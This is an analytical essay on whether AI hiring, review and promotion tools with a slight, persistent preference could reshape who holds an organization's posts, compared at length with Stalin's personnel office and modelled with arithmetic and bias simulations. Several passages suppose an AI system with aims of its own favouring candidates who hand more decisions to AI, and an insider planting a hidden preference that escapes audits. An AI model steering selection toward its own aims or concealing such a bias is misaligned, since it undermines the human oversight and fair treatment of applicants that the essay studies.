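# AI in hiring, performance reviews and promotion as a form of control over who holds an organization's posts

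## How AI takes part in personnel decisions, and the claim to be tested

Many employers now use artificial intelligence at some point between advertising a job and deciding who gets a promotion. Some of the software just copies names, degrees and dates from a résumé into a database. Other products score or rank people. The newer ones run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to read and write language from large amounts of text. An LLM can read a whole application, compare it with the job description and write a paragraph about the candidate. Most of the public argument about these tools concerns fairness to applicants, particularly women, older people and ethnic minorities. The question here is what happens to an organization if the software slightly favors one kind of person, year after year.

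Suppose an insurance company receives 1,000 applications a year for its trainee scheme, and its software gives slightly higher scores to people who write deferentially. Nobody at the company asked for this, and the difference is too small to notice in any single case. But the trainees become team leaders, some team leaders become heads of department, and the same software helps write their reviews. After ten years the company might have a different sort of manager, though human judgment or chance could cancel the effect. The usual historical comparison is with Stalin, whose hold on the Soviet Communist Party many accounts trace to the Secretariat, the office that handled its appointments.

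### From advertisement to promotion

The personnel pipeline is the chain of decisions that runs from the job advertisement through shortlist, hire, evaluation and promotion. Before anyone applies, a manager decides that a post exists and what it pays, and software can then write the advertisement and choose where it appears. SHRM's *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026), a survey report from the US professional association for human-resources (HR) staff, lists job-ad programming, the automated placing of advertisements, among the common uses of AI. Placement matters because people who never see the advertisement do not appear in any statistics about applicants.

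A parser turns each application into fields such as employers, dates and skills. This is mostly clerical work, and the recruiter still decides which requirements are essential, but a wrong field can get an applicant rejected before a person reads the application. In a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to sift applications, one plaintiff says that some of her rejections cited a minimum requirement she met, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The article does not establish what caused the mismatch.

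The next step is ranking, which is done by a screening tool (software that scores, ranks or filters applicants or employees before a person decides). The recruiter can usually set the criteria and the cut-off, and formally draws up the shortlist. But a recruiter with 1,000 applications and time to read 50 will start at the top of the list, so the other 950 applicants lose their chance without any human rejecting them.

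The dispute with Workday is largely about this point. Derek Mobley, who sued in 2023, says the company's software rejected him between 80 and 100 times because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. Workday told ITPro that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control of the process. The plaintiffs answer that the screening filters people out, in part through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment history. Judge Rita Lin has allowed the case to go forward as a class action, but that ruling does not decide whether the allegations are true. The two descriptions can both be true, because a customer can control the settings and give final approval without ever seeing the lowest-ranked applicants.

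At the interview stage, software can schedule the interview, transcribe the answers and score them, and some employers let an AI system conduct the interview itself. A hiring manager normally meets the finalists, picks one and agrees the pay. The manager can weigh the AI's score or summary against their own impression of the candidates, whereas the recruiter at the ranking stage mostly has no such impression.

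The same pattern continues after hiring. Software can set an employee's targets and keep a leaderboard of results. An LLM can draft the annual review from a manager's notes, and the manager edits and signs it. When a senior post is vacant, a system can list employees who look ready for it, and a manager or committee chooses from the list. The committee will probably read the old reviews, so a phrase that a model put into a draft can affect a promotion decision three years later.

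### How many employers do this

Estimates of how many employers use AI in HR vary widely depending on who is asked. SHRM surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025, and 39% said their HR function had adopted AI. Recruiting was the most common area, at 27%. Overall adoption was 60% among extra-large organizations and 33% among small ones, so the share of jobs that pass through an HR department with AI is probably higher than the share of employers that have it. SHRM sells an AI credential to HR staff, which gives it some interest in the subject, though its figure is well below other estimates.

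The other figures deserve less trust. HireVue, which sells hiring software, says seven in ten companies use AI in HR and recruitment, and ITPro repeats the figure. A notice from the Wisconsin accountants' institute (WICPA), *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), reports that 73% of hiring managers use AI in hiring decisions and that 65% say it rejects applicants before any human review. Part of the gap may be real, since a manager who pastes two résumés into a chatbot is using AI in a hiring decision even if the HR department has adopted nothing. The 65% figure would be important if it held up, because it describes rejections that no person reviews first, but it is weak evidence because the notice names no sponsor and gives no sample to judge it by.

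European figures show the same spread. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) compares several surveys of algorithmic management, meaning software that does part of a manager's job. In one survey, it affects 42.3% of workers in the EU; in another, only 14.5% of firms use it. The surveys count different things and word their questions differently. EPRS adds that most current applications assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions.

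The best numbers on the evaluation stage come from an OECD survey that asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about the software their firms provide. About 90% of the US managers said their firms had tools for evaluating workers, compared with an average of 35% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, tools that reward good work were more common (23%) than tools that sanction poor work (14%). These figures cover software in general, much of which is not AI. The OECD's fifteen categories of use also do not include drafting a review or recommending a promotion, and SHRM lists talent management, which usually includes promotion, among the areas where employers have adopted AI least. This weakens the parallel with Stalin, because AI so far has a much smaller documented role in choosing an organization's leaders than in hiring.

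### Steering and its possible origins

Steering here means a consistent preference in a personnel pipeline, whatever its origin, for a trait that the employer did not ask for. "Preference" means only a pattern in the results, in which people with the trait do better than otherwise equal people without it. If a bank tells its software to favour accounting degrees and the software does so, that is not steering. Non-demographic steering is based on traits such as opinions, writing style or deference, rather than race, sex, age or another legally protected category. Demographic and non-demographic steering can overlap. A gap in someone's employment history is not a protected category, but illness and disability often cause such gaps, which is why the plaintiffs in the Workday case call them a proxy.

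A preference of this kind could get into the software by accident. Models pick up patterns from the text they learn from and from post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant with particular habits and values. In 2018 Amazon withdrew a recruiting tool it was testing, after it became clear that the tool was systematically filtering out women's résumés. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) found in *Monocultural Biases* that post-trained versions of current models were 3.6% less likely than their base versions to call back older applicants.

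A person could also plant a bias based on a particular trait. That person might be a developer at the company that trains the model, an engineer at the firm that builds the hiring product, or an administrator at the employer who can edit the tool's instructions. They would presumably choose a trait that nobody checks. The Workday case is not an example of this, because Judge Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and the rest of the case concerns the software's effects.

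The last possibility is that the AI system has aims of its own and favours people who suit them, such as candidates who seem likely to hand more decisions to AI. None of the cases above requires this explanation. For example, it is hard to see how a workforce under 35 would serve a model's aims.

The scores could look identical in all three cases, which makes the cases easy to confuse, but evidence for one does not establish another. An experiment that finds a stable bias in ten models does not show whether anyone put it there. Researchers can also demonstrate that an insider could plant a preference without showing that any insider has done so. The origin of a preference also affects what to expect next. An accidental preference may vanish or change direction when the vendor updates the model, but a person who planted one has a reason to restore it if an update removes it.

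### Measuring a preference

Suppose 500 of the insurance company's 1,000 applicants write deferentially and 500 do not, and the two groups are equally good. The software passes 110 of the deferential writers and 100 of the others.

The selection rate is the share of a group's candidates who pass a given stage. Here it is 110/500, or 22%, for the deferential writers and 100/500, or 20%, for everyone else. The relative selection rate, *w*, is the selection rate of people with the trait divided by that of people without it, so *w* = 22/20 = 1.10. A value of 1 would mean no preference.

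Auditors mostly use the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. For the non-deferential applicants it is 20/22, or about 0.91. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so the company is well above the threshold. If 100 of the others still passed, the software would have to pass more than 125 deferential writers, a *w* above 1.25, for the ratio to fall below 0.8. Even then, an audit would detect the difference only if someone calculated the ratio for deference. An audit by sex would give a ratio of 1.0 if deferential writing were equally common among men and women and the tool treated them alike in other respects.

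### The claim

The fullest statement of the general worry that people could lose power through a long series of ordinary administrative choices is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper on how societies might lose control to AI without a sudden takeover. It says little about personnel, but it names hiring among the decisions that businesses may increasingly hand to AI. It expects competition to push firms in that direction, since those that insist on strict human oversight will be slower. It also treats governments' dependence on human staff as a check on power. Officials apply the law with discretion, soldiers and police can refuse an order, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus. The paper adds that this check could erode without anyone planning it, because the incentives to adopt AI are enough.

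The paper warns that AI will replace the people in those posts. Steering would weaken the same check while keeping humans in the posts, because the selection process would gradually fill them with people who are less inclined to refuse. The paper does not make this second argument, which needs its own support and has six steps.

1. AI sits over selection. It ranks, scores or describes enough of the candidates, for enough of the posts that matter, to affect who gets them.
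2. It has a consistent preference. The lean goes the same way across jobs, years and versions of the model. If it changes direction with every update, much of the effect cancels out.
3. Human deciders pass the preference on. Recruiters and managers mostly accept the ranking, or correct it too rarely to matter.
4. The effect accumulates. A small advantage at the shortlist adds to another in the annual review and another at promotion, faster than outside hires and ordinary turnover dilute it.
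5. Nobody notices, or nobody notices in time.
6. The changed staff gives someone control. The people whom the process favoured must act differently in office, and in a way that some person, group or system can use.

Survey responses about oversight partly support the fifth step and partly count against it. In SHRM's survey, 56% said they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments, and an employer who doesn't check whether a tool works is unlikely to find a slight bias in its output. Some jurisdictions now require audits or disclosure, but 57% of HR professionals in US states with rules on AI in employment did not know the rules existed. Of the managers in the OECD survey who use algorithmic management, 27% said they could not follow the logic of its decisions. But nearly 90% said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, regular software audits or a complaints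 channel. The OECD says more research is needed on how well these safeguards work.

The claim holds only if every step is true, so it is less likely than any single step. If each step had an 80% chance of being true and the steps were independent, the claim would have about a one in four chance. The steps are not really independent (for example, the effects of a preference have longer to accumulate if nobody notices it), so the figure only illustrates why the most plausible step is a poor guide to the whole claim.

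Whether the preference leads to control also depends on where it came from. If it is an accident of training, the first five steps could all be true and the organization would end up with an odd and perhaps unfair mix of staff, but no one new would be in charge. To gain control, someone would have to discover the preference and find a use for it. A person who plants a preference has a use in mind from the start, but must keep the preference in place and hidden through years of software updates and changes of vendor.

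## Stalin's personnel office: what the historical record shows

The comparison with Stalin depends on what his personnel office did, and historians disagree. In the standard account, he used appointments to fill the Communist Party with people who owed him their jobs and voted to keep him in power. Since the Soviet archives opened in the early 1990s, some historians have argued that the office was too overworked to do this.

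On paper, local party organizations sent delegates to a congress, the congress elected a Central Committee, and the Central Committee elected three smaller bodies to do the daily work. The Politburo decided policy. The Organizational Bureau, or Orgburo, dealt with the party's organization and its senior posts. The Secretariat, the administrative office, handled personnel files and assignments. The party also controlled the state, so choosing who ran a provincial party committee in practice meant choosing who ran the province.

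### The machinery after April 1922

The party set up the Secretariat in August 1917 as a clerical office. Its secretaries had "purely technical" functions, such as paperwork and letters to the regions, according to Archontology's *USSR*, a reference page on Soviet officeholders. On 3 April 1922 the Central Committee elected Stalin, Vyacheslav Molotov and Valerian Kuibyshev as secretaries, with Stalin in the new post of General Secretary. *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* (1922), a notice in the party newspaper Pravda, gives the appointment only one sentence and then lists the hours when each secretary would receive visitors.

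The most relevant part of the Secretariat is Uchraspred, its records and assignment department, which the party created in 1920 to control the mobilization, transfer and appointment of members. It concentrated first on party posts, while the Orgburo handled the highest ones, and by early 1923 it was filling posts down to county level. Uchraspred reported to the party congress of April 1923 that it had made more than 10,000 assignments in the previous year. These details come from the political scientist Merle Fainsod, whom Souvarine quotes in *Stalin* (1978). In 1924 the party merged Uchraspred with another department to form Orgraspred, which placed 8,761 party workers between the congresses of 1925 and 1927 and about 11,000 in the two years before the congress of 1930.

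The centre also collected a great deal of information. Podsheldolkin (1991), in *The Origins of the Stalinist Bureaucracy*, used party archives still closed to most researchers and found that provincial committees had to send the Secretariat secret, informational and statistical reports. The Secretariat's travelling inspectors, called instructors, examined more than two thirds of the regional organizations during 1922. Officially the instructors could not decide anything, but regional committees almost never rejected their main proposals. By December the Secretariat had 275 officials and 372 technical staff. Podsheldolkin apparently wrote the article for a symposium on Trotsky, and he blames Stalin throughout, so his figures deserve more trust than his claims about motives.

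Local elections continued, but they decided less and less. From August 1922, party rules required higher bodies to approve the secretaries of district and provincial committees. Podsheldolkin counted 191 provincial secretaries who served between the summer of 1922 and the autumn of 1923. Local members had elected 97 of them, and the centre had "recommended" or directly appointed the other 94. From 1923 the party also drew up the nomenklatura, lists of posts that could be filled only with approval from a given party body. Rees writes in *Leaders and Their Institutions* that the Politburo's minutes show it confirming a vast number of these appointments, most of which the Orgburo had already processed.

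Probably no one above the Secretariat looked closely at many of these cases. Wheatcroft (2004), in *From Team-Stalin to Degenerate Tyranny*, counts 53 Orgburo meetings in 1922. To review all 10,000 assignments, the Orgburo would have had to consider about 190 at each meeting. The Politburo dealt with roughly 1,600 items that year, on everything from foreign policy to the economy. Podsheldolkin says the Orgburo approved the Secretariat's recommendations "almost mechanically", though this is a passing remark about a decision on rest homes for officials.

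### The circular flow of power

Historians associate the phrase "circular flow of power" with the American scholar Robert V. Daniels. Harris (2009), in *Stalin as General Secretary*, describes the idea, then disputes it. In this account, the General Secretary appoints a provincial secretary and protects him in the job, and the provincial secretary then votes for him at the party congress. The congress elects the Central Committee, which elects the Secretariat, so the General Secretary keeps his post and can appoint more provincial secretaries. Each round is easier than the last because fewer opponents remain to vote against him.

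Wheatcroft writes that Daniels also argued that Central Committee seats came more or less automatically with certain jobs. If so, whoever made appointments to those jobs also chose who sat on the committee. Souvarine retells George Bernard Shaw's joke about this circular arrangement, in which Stalin was secretary of a committee whose members he had appointed so that they could appoint him.

Much evidence supports this account. In the paper *Stalin*, Rigby (1983), a historian of the party's membership, describes how Stalin packed the Central Committee with his clients and their clients during the 1920s, a process that was almost complete by 1930. Rigby also explains that these people stayed loyal while Stalin was fighting his rivals because they expected to lose their positions if he lost.

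Party officials had material reasons to keep their posts. According to Podsheldolkin, the Orgburo set the minimum monthly pay of a regional secretary at 43 roubles in July 1922, when the average wage in the country was under 7. Officials also received food, housing and medical care, in a year when much of the country was hungry. A bad posting could be a severe punishment. Souvarine imagines an official called Ivanov, who has waited years for a room for his family and whom the assignment department then sends to the far north of Siberia. Ivanov can still support the opposition from there, but he has strong reasons to reconcile with the leadership.

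Ivanov is invented, and Souvarine, a former communist who helped publish Lenin's criticisms of Stalin, was not a neutral observer. But there were real cases, such as Mikhail Tomsky's. In 1921 a trade-union congress adopted a motion that the party leadership disliked, and the leadership sent Tomsky, one of the men responsible, to Turkestan. Stalin became General Secretary a year later, and members had complained about such postings as early as 1920, so he inherited the method from colleagues who later suffered from it.

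### The case against the standard account

James Harris, a historian at the University of Leeds, has worked in the central party archives and in regional ones in Ukraine and the Urals. In his view, the Secretariat lacked the capacity to do what the standard account requires. The party grew from about 20,000 members in February 1917 to more than 500,000 by the middle of the 1920s, and the newcomers were on average much less educated. *The Bolshevik Party Transformed* (Harris, 2017) describes an office that was trying to set up basic records while supplying staff to a fast-growing network of local organizations. It could barely cope, and was assigning people "completely blindly", according to a document in its own files. Harris found very little evidence in the archives that Stalin used the Secretariat to appoint people for their loyalty to him.

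If that is right, something else must explain why provincial officials supported Stalin. Harris points to conditions in the provinces. Local organizations suffered from constant infighting, partly because nobody was sure who was responsible for what. Secretaries had small budgets, few competent staff and, until 1922, a famine to deal with. In late 1923 Trotsky demanded that members elect all party committees and that the centre stop assigning officials to posts. The provincial secretaries saw this as a threat to the little stability they had achieved. They therefore sided with the Politburo majority, which included Stalin, and raised few objections when the party expelled Trotsky in 1927.

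The Secretariat still plays a part in this version. In *Joseph Stalin*, the introduction to a collection of essays on Stalin's rule, Davies and Harris summarize Harris's argument that the office was invaluable to Stalin because it kept him informed about what party officials wanted. Many wanted less democracy inside the party. Stalin encouraged that feeling and used it to frustrate his rivals and limit the spread of their ideas. Many officials voted for him because they thought he served their interests. They became less sure when he imposed the impossible targets of the First Five-Year Plan at the end of the 1920s, but by then they had helped to destroy the party's means of questioning its leaders and could do little about it.

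The votes do little to distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that provincial secretaries would support Stalin. Harris's archival evidence is stronger on the Secretariat's general workload than on the few appointments that mattered most. An office could assign most of 10,000 people blindly and still choose 100 provincial secretaries with care. Stalin might also have avoided writing down that he wanted a man for personal loyalty. But the standard account has relied heavily on the fact that Stalin won, which doesn't show that he won because he controlled appointments.

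Rees also thinks that historians may have exaggerated the role of the Secretariat and Orgburo, and points out that Stalin attended none of their formal meetings from 1929. His absence is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wheatcroft's table shows that he attended 94 of the two bodies' 122 meetings in 1922 and 45 of 91 in 1923, when the personnel system was taking shape. By the time he stopped attending, he had defeated or nearly defeated his rivals, and his lieutenants could run the meetings for him.

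The disagreement is also narrower than it first appears. Rigby's officials and Harris's both act from self-interest, Rigby's by staying with Stalin because they would fall with him. Davies and Harris accept that machine politics played a crucial role in the defeat of Stalin's opponents. The remaining question is whether Stalin's appointments created his support or whether it already existed. This is the question that matters for the comparison with AI, because the claim about steering is that selection changes what an organization's staff are like.

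### Why the earlier secretaries did not gain the same power

Several people ran the Secretariat before Stalin. Archontology lists Elena Stasova from March 1919, Nikolai Krestinsky from November 1919, and Molotov, with two colleagues, from March 1921. They had broadly similar duties, but none of them came to dominate the party, so control of the personnel office was not enough on its own to achieve that. Molotov spent the next three decades as Stalin's subordinate, and Krestinsky became a defendant in one of the Moscow show trials.

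Part of the difference came from the office itself. Uchraspred did not exist when Stasova took over, and the rule that higher bodies had to approve local secretaries came after Stalin's appointment. The earlier teams also had little time, whereas Stalin stayed in the post. The Central Committee replaced Krestinsky's team of 1920 after eleven months and the team of 1921 after about a year, too soon for either to appoint many people and then benefit from their votes at several congresses.

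Stalin also had more sources of power outside the office than his predecessors. In 1922 he sat on the Politburo and the Orgburo and headed two government ministries. At that year's congress Evgeny Preobrazhensky, a former secretary, asked whether one man could do all this, and Lenin defended the arrangement by saying the party was short of people. The Politburo seat cannot fully explain Stalin's advantage, since Krestinsky had held one too. But Stalin also had allies there, Kamenev and Zinoviev, who wanted to keep Trotsky from succeeding Lenin.

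Stalin was also lucky. Lenin had his first stroke in May 1922, less than two months after Stalin's appointment, and took almost no part in politics until October. By the end of the year he was warning that Stalin had concentrated immense power in his hands, but he was too ill to do much about it. Trotsky was ill for much of 1923 and often missed Politburo meetings. The general public still barely knew Stalin, and *Revolution and Politics in Russia* describes him as a man who accumulated power before he became famous. But according to Rees, insiders already considered him the favourite to succeed Lenin, and he had a reputation as a skilled political fighter with a huge capacity for administrative work.

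This suggests that the personnel office greatly increased Stalin's power, but that he already had a good deal of it and knew what he wanted. A less ambitious secretary with the same files might only have made the party run better.

### The Secretariat and an AI pipeline compared

Stalin's personnel office and hiring software are most alike in the kind of work they do. The work looks clerical, so the people in charge pay little attention to who does it or how. Senior Bolsheviks preferred to argue about policy and left the filing and postings to others. Recruiters leave screening to software for a similar reason, since few people enjoy reading 1,000 applications. Siegelbaum notes in *Lenin's Succession* that the Secretariat was not a particularly exalted institution at the time. The software that sorts job applications at an insurance company has similarly low status.

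Both the Secretariat and an AI system depend on information about candidates, and the AI system may be better at processing it. The Secretariat received reports from everywhere, but if Harris is right, its staff could not absorb them and sent people to posts without knowing much about them. An LLM can process every application in full and apply the same criteria to all of them. If the Secretariat failed to select for loyalty because it lacked the time to read, an LLM largely removes that obstacle. However, a screening tool normally works on one employer's candidates, whereas the Secretariat dealt with the whole party. The tool also usually has less to go on than Stalin's card index, which, according to Souvarine, included gossip, denunciations and secret reports.

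Both also make recommendations in bulk to people who check few of them. The instructors of 1922 are probably the nearest historical equivalent to a screening tool: they had no formal power to decide, but the committees accepted their main proposals. Workday says that its customers make every decision, and the instructors could have said the same of the committees. But the instructors came from the centre, and a committee that refused them might suffer for it. A recruiter can overrule a ranking without fear of the software, so whether recruiters do so in practice needs separate evidence.

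The parallel becomes much weaker once the candidate has the job. A provincial secretary whom the centre had "recommended" knew that he owed it his post. A trainee at the insurance company does not know that the software gave her two extra points for writing deferentially. If she is grateful to anyone, it will be the manager who interviewed her. She has no patron if the software's preference is an accident of training. Someone who planted the preference would be a patron, but unlike Stalin, he could not ask the people he favoured for anything without revealing what he did. He would have to choose a trait that makes people useful to him without their knowing it.

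It is also doubtful that an AI tool could protect people's tenure. In the standard account, Stalin could offer a secretary security in return for support. A tool that helps write performance reviews could produce favourable ones for the same people year after year, which would give them some protection. But it could not promise them security, and a new chief executive or a round of redundancies could remove them despite good reviews.

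Companies have almost no equivalent of the votes. Employees do not elect the firm that supplies the software or the managers who configure it. The closest thing to a circular flow would run through purchasing, with contracts in place of votes. If the software favoured candidates who are comfortable handing decisions to AI, those who became managers might renew the contract and extend the software to promotions. This is only a conjecture, and the loop would be slow, because few of the people hired would ever get to choose software. The loop would be shorter in bodies that elect their leaders, such as political parties, trade unions and professional associations, if they used AI to select their paid officials.

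Rewards and punishments exist in an AI pipeline, but they work differently. Software that affects reviews affects pay, and some of the firms in the OECD's survey of managers already use software to reward or sanction staff. Employees may learn what the tool rates highly and adapt. At the insurance company, people might notice who gets promoted and start to write deferentially, so the trait could spread faster than it would through selection alone. But the tool normally cannot identify someone who disobeyed a particular person last week and punish him for it. Someone would have to give it that information and tell it whom to punish, and it would then be an ordinary instrument of a human boss.

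### Like-minded staff and obedient staff

These differences matter because staff can be useful in two ways to someone who wants control. Obedient staff do what a particular person tells them, including things they dislike and things nobody foresaw when they were hired. Like-minded staff share a disposition, so they tend to make similar choices without instructions, but only on questions where that disposition matters. They may resist on other questions.

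Steering can plausibly produce like-minded staff, since it only selects people for a trait. Obedience usually also needs gratitude, fear or the hope of a reward. As Podsheldolkin quotes him, Stalin told the party congress of 1923 that officials should be people who could treat the party's directives as their own. Podsheldolkin takes this as a policy of choosing men personally loyal to Stalin. Read literally, it describes like-minded officials who are loyal to the party line rather than to Stalin himself.

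The later history of the Central Committee shows that Stalin could not make its members obey just by choosing them, and that he also needed terror. By 1934 he had been placing his supporters on it for about a decade. Yet Rigby describes a group in which some members wanted a say in policy and, during 1934, quietly discussed replacing Stalin with Sergei Kirov, the party chief in Leningrad. Rigby calls this story fairly well attested, though Rees traces one version of it to an émigré historian, Boris Nicolaevsky, and treats it as an assertion. By 1939 four fifths of the 1934 Central Committee had gone, and most of them were dead. Rigby thinks the main purpose of the purge was to destroy the supporters who had wavered and to frighten the rest. It seems to have worked, because 61% of the full members elected in 1939 were still there in 1952.

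A shared disposition can do lasting damage if it leads people to give up a check on power that they cannot get back, even if they agree with the leader about nothing else. In Harris's account, the provincial secretaries were not under Stalin's control and shared little more than a dislike of elections and infighting, but that was enough for them to help close down debate inside the party. When they later disagreed with him about the Five-Year Plan, they no longer had any way to act on their disagreement.

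Deference is an awkward case because it is itself a tendency to obey. If the insurance company's software fills its management with deferential people, they will be less likely to refuse an improper order. But they will defer to whoever is above them, starting with the company's existing directors. A vendor's engineer who planted the preference would gain nothing from it unless he could also make his instructions come from the top. Those who already run the organization are best placed to benefit, and they could do so without planning anything or even knowing about the preference.

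The Soviet case therefore gives the claim about steering less support than the usual comparison implies. If the standard account is correct, selection helped bring Stalin to power, but through debts, threats and votes that an AI pipeline mostly lacks. If Harris is correct, officials helped Stalin to power without being personally loyal to him, which is closer to what steering might achieve. But their shared outlook came from the conditions they worked in, and the personnel office had not selected them for it. In neither account did an office gain control of an organization by changing its character through a slight preference.

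## How a small preference adds up: arithmetic and simulation

The Soviet record does not settle whether a slight preference can change who staffs an organization, but arithmetic can show how big the change would be if the preference existed and lasted. The size depends mostly on how many times the preference acts on the same people. A tool that affects only hiring changes the make-up of the staff by a few percentage points and then has no further effect. If it also affects every promotion, it can change the top ranks a great deal, but this takes decades.

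### A single stage

Suppose a share *p* of the candidates has some trait, and the tool passes them at *w* times the rate of everyone else. If it passes a fraction *r* of the others, it passes a fraction *wr* of those with the trait. Out of *N* candidates, *wrpN* people with the trait get through, and *r*(1 − *p*)*N* people without it. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two removes *r* and *N*:

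share with the trait among those selected = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

The result is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of people with the trait for each person without it. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) before a stage, and the stage multiplies them by *w*, however many people it lets through. At the insurance company, half the applicants write deferentially and *w* is 1.10, so 52.4% of the people who pass are deferential writers.

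### Hiring alone

Now suppose the preference is stronger, with *w* = 1.25. Each year 15% of the company's staff leave, and the company replaces them from the same pool of applicants. The staff starts out half deferential, and each intake is 55.6% deferential. In the first year the share rises by 15% of the gap between the two, or about 0.8 points. Each later rise is smaller because the gap has narrowed. The share reaches about 53.1% after five years and 54.5% after ten. It never passes 55.6%, because the applicant pool stays half deferential.

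Growth makes the share rise faster but does not raise the maximum it can reach. If the company also grew by 30% a year, the share would reach 54.9% after five years, because newcomers would soon outnumber the original staff. The Communist Party of the early 1920s was an extreme case of such growth.

The hiring-only case is closest to current practice, since SHRM's survey found that AI is used mainly in recruiting. A 4.5-point rise over ten years might be unfair to thousands of applicants, but it would not give anyone control of an insurance company.

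### Hiring and promotion together

Promotion compounds the effect because the tool has already filtered the pool. It helped to hire the candidates for a first promotion and to promote the candidates for a second. If the same preference acts at six stages (one hiring decision and five promotions), it multiplies the odds by *w*⁶.

| Share with the trait after | *w* = 1.1 | *w* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
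| Hiring | 52.4% | 55.6% |
| First promotion | 54.8% | 61.0% |
| Second promotion | 57.1% | 66.1% |
| Third promotion | 59.4% | 70.9% |
| Fourth promotion | 61.7% | 75.3% |
| Fifth promotion | 63.9% | 79.2% |

With *w* = 1.25, the impact ratio is exactly 0.8 at every stage, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. Yet an applicant with the trait is 3.8 times as likely to reach the top as an applicant without it. If 10% of applicants had the trait, about 30% of the people at the top would have it.

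An organization would take a long time to reach these final figures. Suppose half the people at every level are deferential at the start, 15% of the people at each level leave each year, and the company fills each vacancy from the level below. With *w* = 1.25, the top level is about 58% deferential after ten years and 66% after twenty. With *w* = 1.1, it is a little under 54% after ten years. The change is slow because the tool has barely filtered the people promoted early on, and those it has filtered six times need most of a career to climb that far.

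### When the assumptions fail

The table assumes that people with and without the trait leave at the same rate, and small differences in that rate change the result a lot. In the hiring-only case, if 18% of deferential staff and 15% of other staff left each year, the deferential share would settle at 51.0% instead of 55.6%. If the rates were reversed, it would settle at 60%. So if deferential employees got bored and left more often, their departures could undo most of the tool's effect without the company knowing that the tool had an effect.

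The preference may also vary between stages. If people make the promotion decisions without AI and have no preference of their own, the share of people with the favoured trait stays at 55.6% at the top, the same as in the rest of the company. If the tool acts at three of the six stages, the share at the top is 66%. If it acts at all six but favours the opposite trait at one, that stage cancels out one of the others, and the share is 71%.

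The table also doesn't account for promotion removing favoured people from the lower ranks. Suppose that each year a level promotes 6.25% of its deferential staff and 5% of the others, and that 15% of both groups leave. Deferential staff then have a 29.4% chance of moving up before they leave, and the others have a 25% chance. The ratio between these chances is 1.18, lower than the 1.25 ratio between the annual promotion rates, because people who miss a promotion one year can get it the next. This lowers the deferential share at the top from 79% to 74%.

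Outside recruitment usually dilutes the effect more. If one in five posts above entry level went to outsiders, half of them deferential, about 66% of those at the top would be deferential. But outsiders dilute the effect only if neither the company's tool nor the firms that trained them favoured deference.

Finally, the formula assumes a new evaluation at every stage, but in practice an organization may reuse the same score or review for years. If a tool gives the favoured group a lead of 0.2 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores vary), six separate evaluations that each pass 46% of people let about 1% through, and 74% of those are from the favoured group. If one unchanging score decides every stage, the six stages amount to a single cut that selects the top 1%, and the favoured group's share is only 63%.

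### Simulated companies

For thirty years, researchers on women's careers have simulated how small biases add up. Their models don't directly address AI, but they represent bias as a number added to people's scores, so the trait could as easily be deference instead of gender. Valian (2005) sets out the underlying idea in *Beyond Gender Schemas*, arguing that people overrate men and underrate women at work in small, barely visible ways, and that these differences accumulate.

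The best-known simulation is in *Male-Female Differences* (Martell, Lane and Emrich, 1996). It models a company with eight levels, with 500 people at the bottom and 10 at the top, where women are initially half the staff at each level. In each round, 15% of employees leave at random, and the people with the highest performance scores on the level below move up. The program adds a few points to every man's score. When sex explained 1% of the variation in scores, women ended up with 35% of the top posts. When it explained 5%, they held 29% of the top posts and 58% of those at the lowest level.

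The 1% figure is larger than it sounds, because it corresponds to a lead of 0.2 standard deviations for men. If a company promotes the top tenth of a group on such scores, about 12% of the men and 8% of the women pass. That is a *w* of 1.4 and an impact ratio of 0.7, which the four-fifths rule would flag. The simulation shows that a bias which explains little of the difference between individuals can have a large effect at the top. But the bias it uses is stronger than either of the two in the table above, so the simulation is sometimes cited for more than it supports.

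Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, reran this simulation and found that the result requires decades of ordinary promotion rounds, a constant gap between men's and women's average ratings, and low, steady, random attrition. When they linked attrition more closely to performance, the bias had less effect. They also found that differences in the spread of scores could matter more than differences in the average, because top jobs go to people with extreme scores. If two groups have the same average but one group's scores vary 20% more, its members are about three times as likely to be in the top 1%. A screening tool could therefore favour a group at the top of the ranking even if it gives that group the same average score as everyone else.

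The original team had already relaxed some of its assumptions in *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007), which modelled companies with 757, 3,578 and 27,531 managers. Women did better in the smaller companies, which have fewer levels and less competition for each post. Even a 5% bias left more women in the upper ranks than the 17% the team was trying to reproduce. Career structure had a bigger effect in their model. When they separated jobs in the main business from support jobs such as personnel, women's share of chief-executive posts fell to between 25% and 30% with no bias in the scores. Adding the 5% bias lowered it to between 5% and 10%. This suggests that steering would do most damage where it adds to another barrier.

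Du, Nordell and Joseph (2022), in *Insidious Nonetheless*, kept the eight levels but replaced the general bias with biases tied to particular events. Their simulated employees work on projects that succeed or fail at random, and each result raises or lowers an employee's standing by about 10 points. After every 24 rounds, 15% of the staff leave and those with the highest standing move up. Women get slightly less credit for successes and slightly more blame for failures, both alone and in mixed teams, and some lose credit for complaining. Women also need 20% more successes than men to qualify for "stretch" projects, which count three times as much. Men held 84% of the top posts when all six biases were present, compared with 50% when there were none.

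The biases in credit did the most harm because they applied to project after project, although a woman lost only about 0.3 points each time. The stretch projects had a large effect on a few careers but came up too rarely to change every level. This fits the experience of the mathematician Lenore Blum, whom Emory University's *This Is How Everyday Sexism Could Stop You From Getting That Promotion* (2021) quotes as writing that small biases pile up and that few of them seem to justify action individually. Similarly, a tool that scores every weekly report might matter more than one used only for promotion decisions.

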